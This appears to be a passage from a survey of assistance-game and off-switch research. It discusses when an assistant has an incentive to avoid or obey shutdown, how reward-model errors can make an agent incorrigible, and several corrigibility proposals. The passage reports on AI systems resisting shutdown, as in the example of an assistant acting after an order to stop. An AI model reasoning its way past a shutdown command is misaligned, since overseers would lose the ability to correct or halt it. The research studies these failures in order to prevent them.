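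More information can lower the payoff if the person ignores what the assistant's decision to wait reveals. In one game, such a person earns 1/2 with coarse information and 1/3 with precise information. Planning in these games is NP-complete, far easier than in general assistance games, because each player acts at most once.

*Human Control* (2023) also relies on the assistant knowing what the person sees. This is one of its conditions for guaranteeing that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should.

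### Is there one goal that both share?

In these games, an assistant sometimes avoids the off switch because doing so gives the person a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues still find this worrying, because a payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the reward model can remove an assistant's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the off-switch example above, suppose a programmer mistakenly has the assistant consider only goals under which the action is worth 4. The assistant then expects to earn 4 by acting even after an order to stop, so it has no reason to obey. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' game but doesn't rely on uncertainty about the person's goal. It gives the assistant a small set of separate utilities, some of which always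 take priority over others. *The Oversight Game* (2025) doesn't rely on uncertainty about the goal either. Its assistant doesn't try to learn what the person wants, and the problem is when to use limited human oversight.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the person may not have a utility function at all. It draws on Isaiah Berlin's argument that some values have no common measure. An assistant can be uncertain about which θ is correct, but the model cannot represent the possibility that none is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) partly addresses this by allowing for preferences that leave some options incomparable.

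Even if both players have well-defined rewards, they may differ. Small differences do little harm in a short task. If the two rewards differ by at most ε at each step, the value of any joint policy differs by at most εT over T steps, so the person loses at most 2εT of reward when both players follow the plan that is best for the assistant's reward instead of the one that is best for the person's. With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, that loss is at most 1. The bound grows with the length of the task. It also assumes that both players follow the plan, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to do so.
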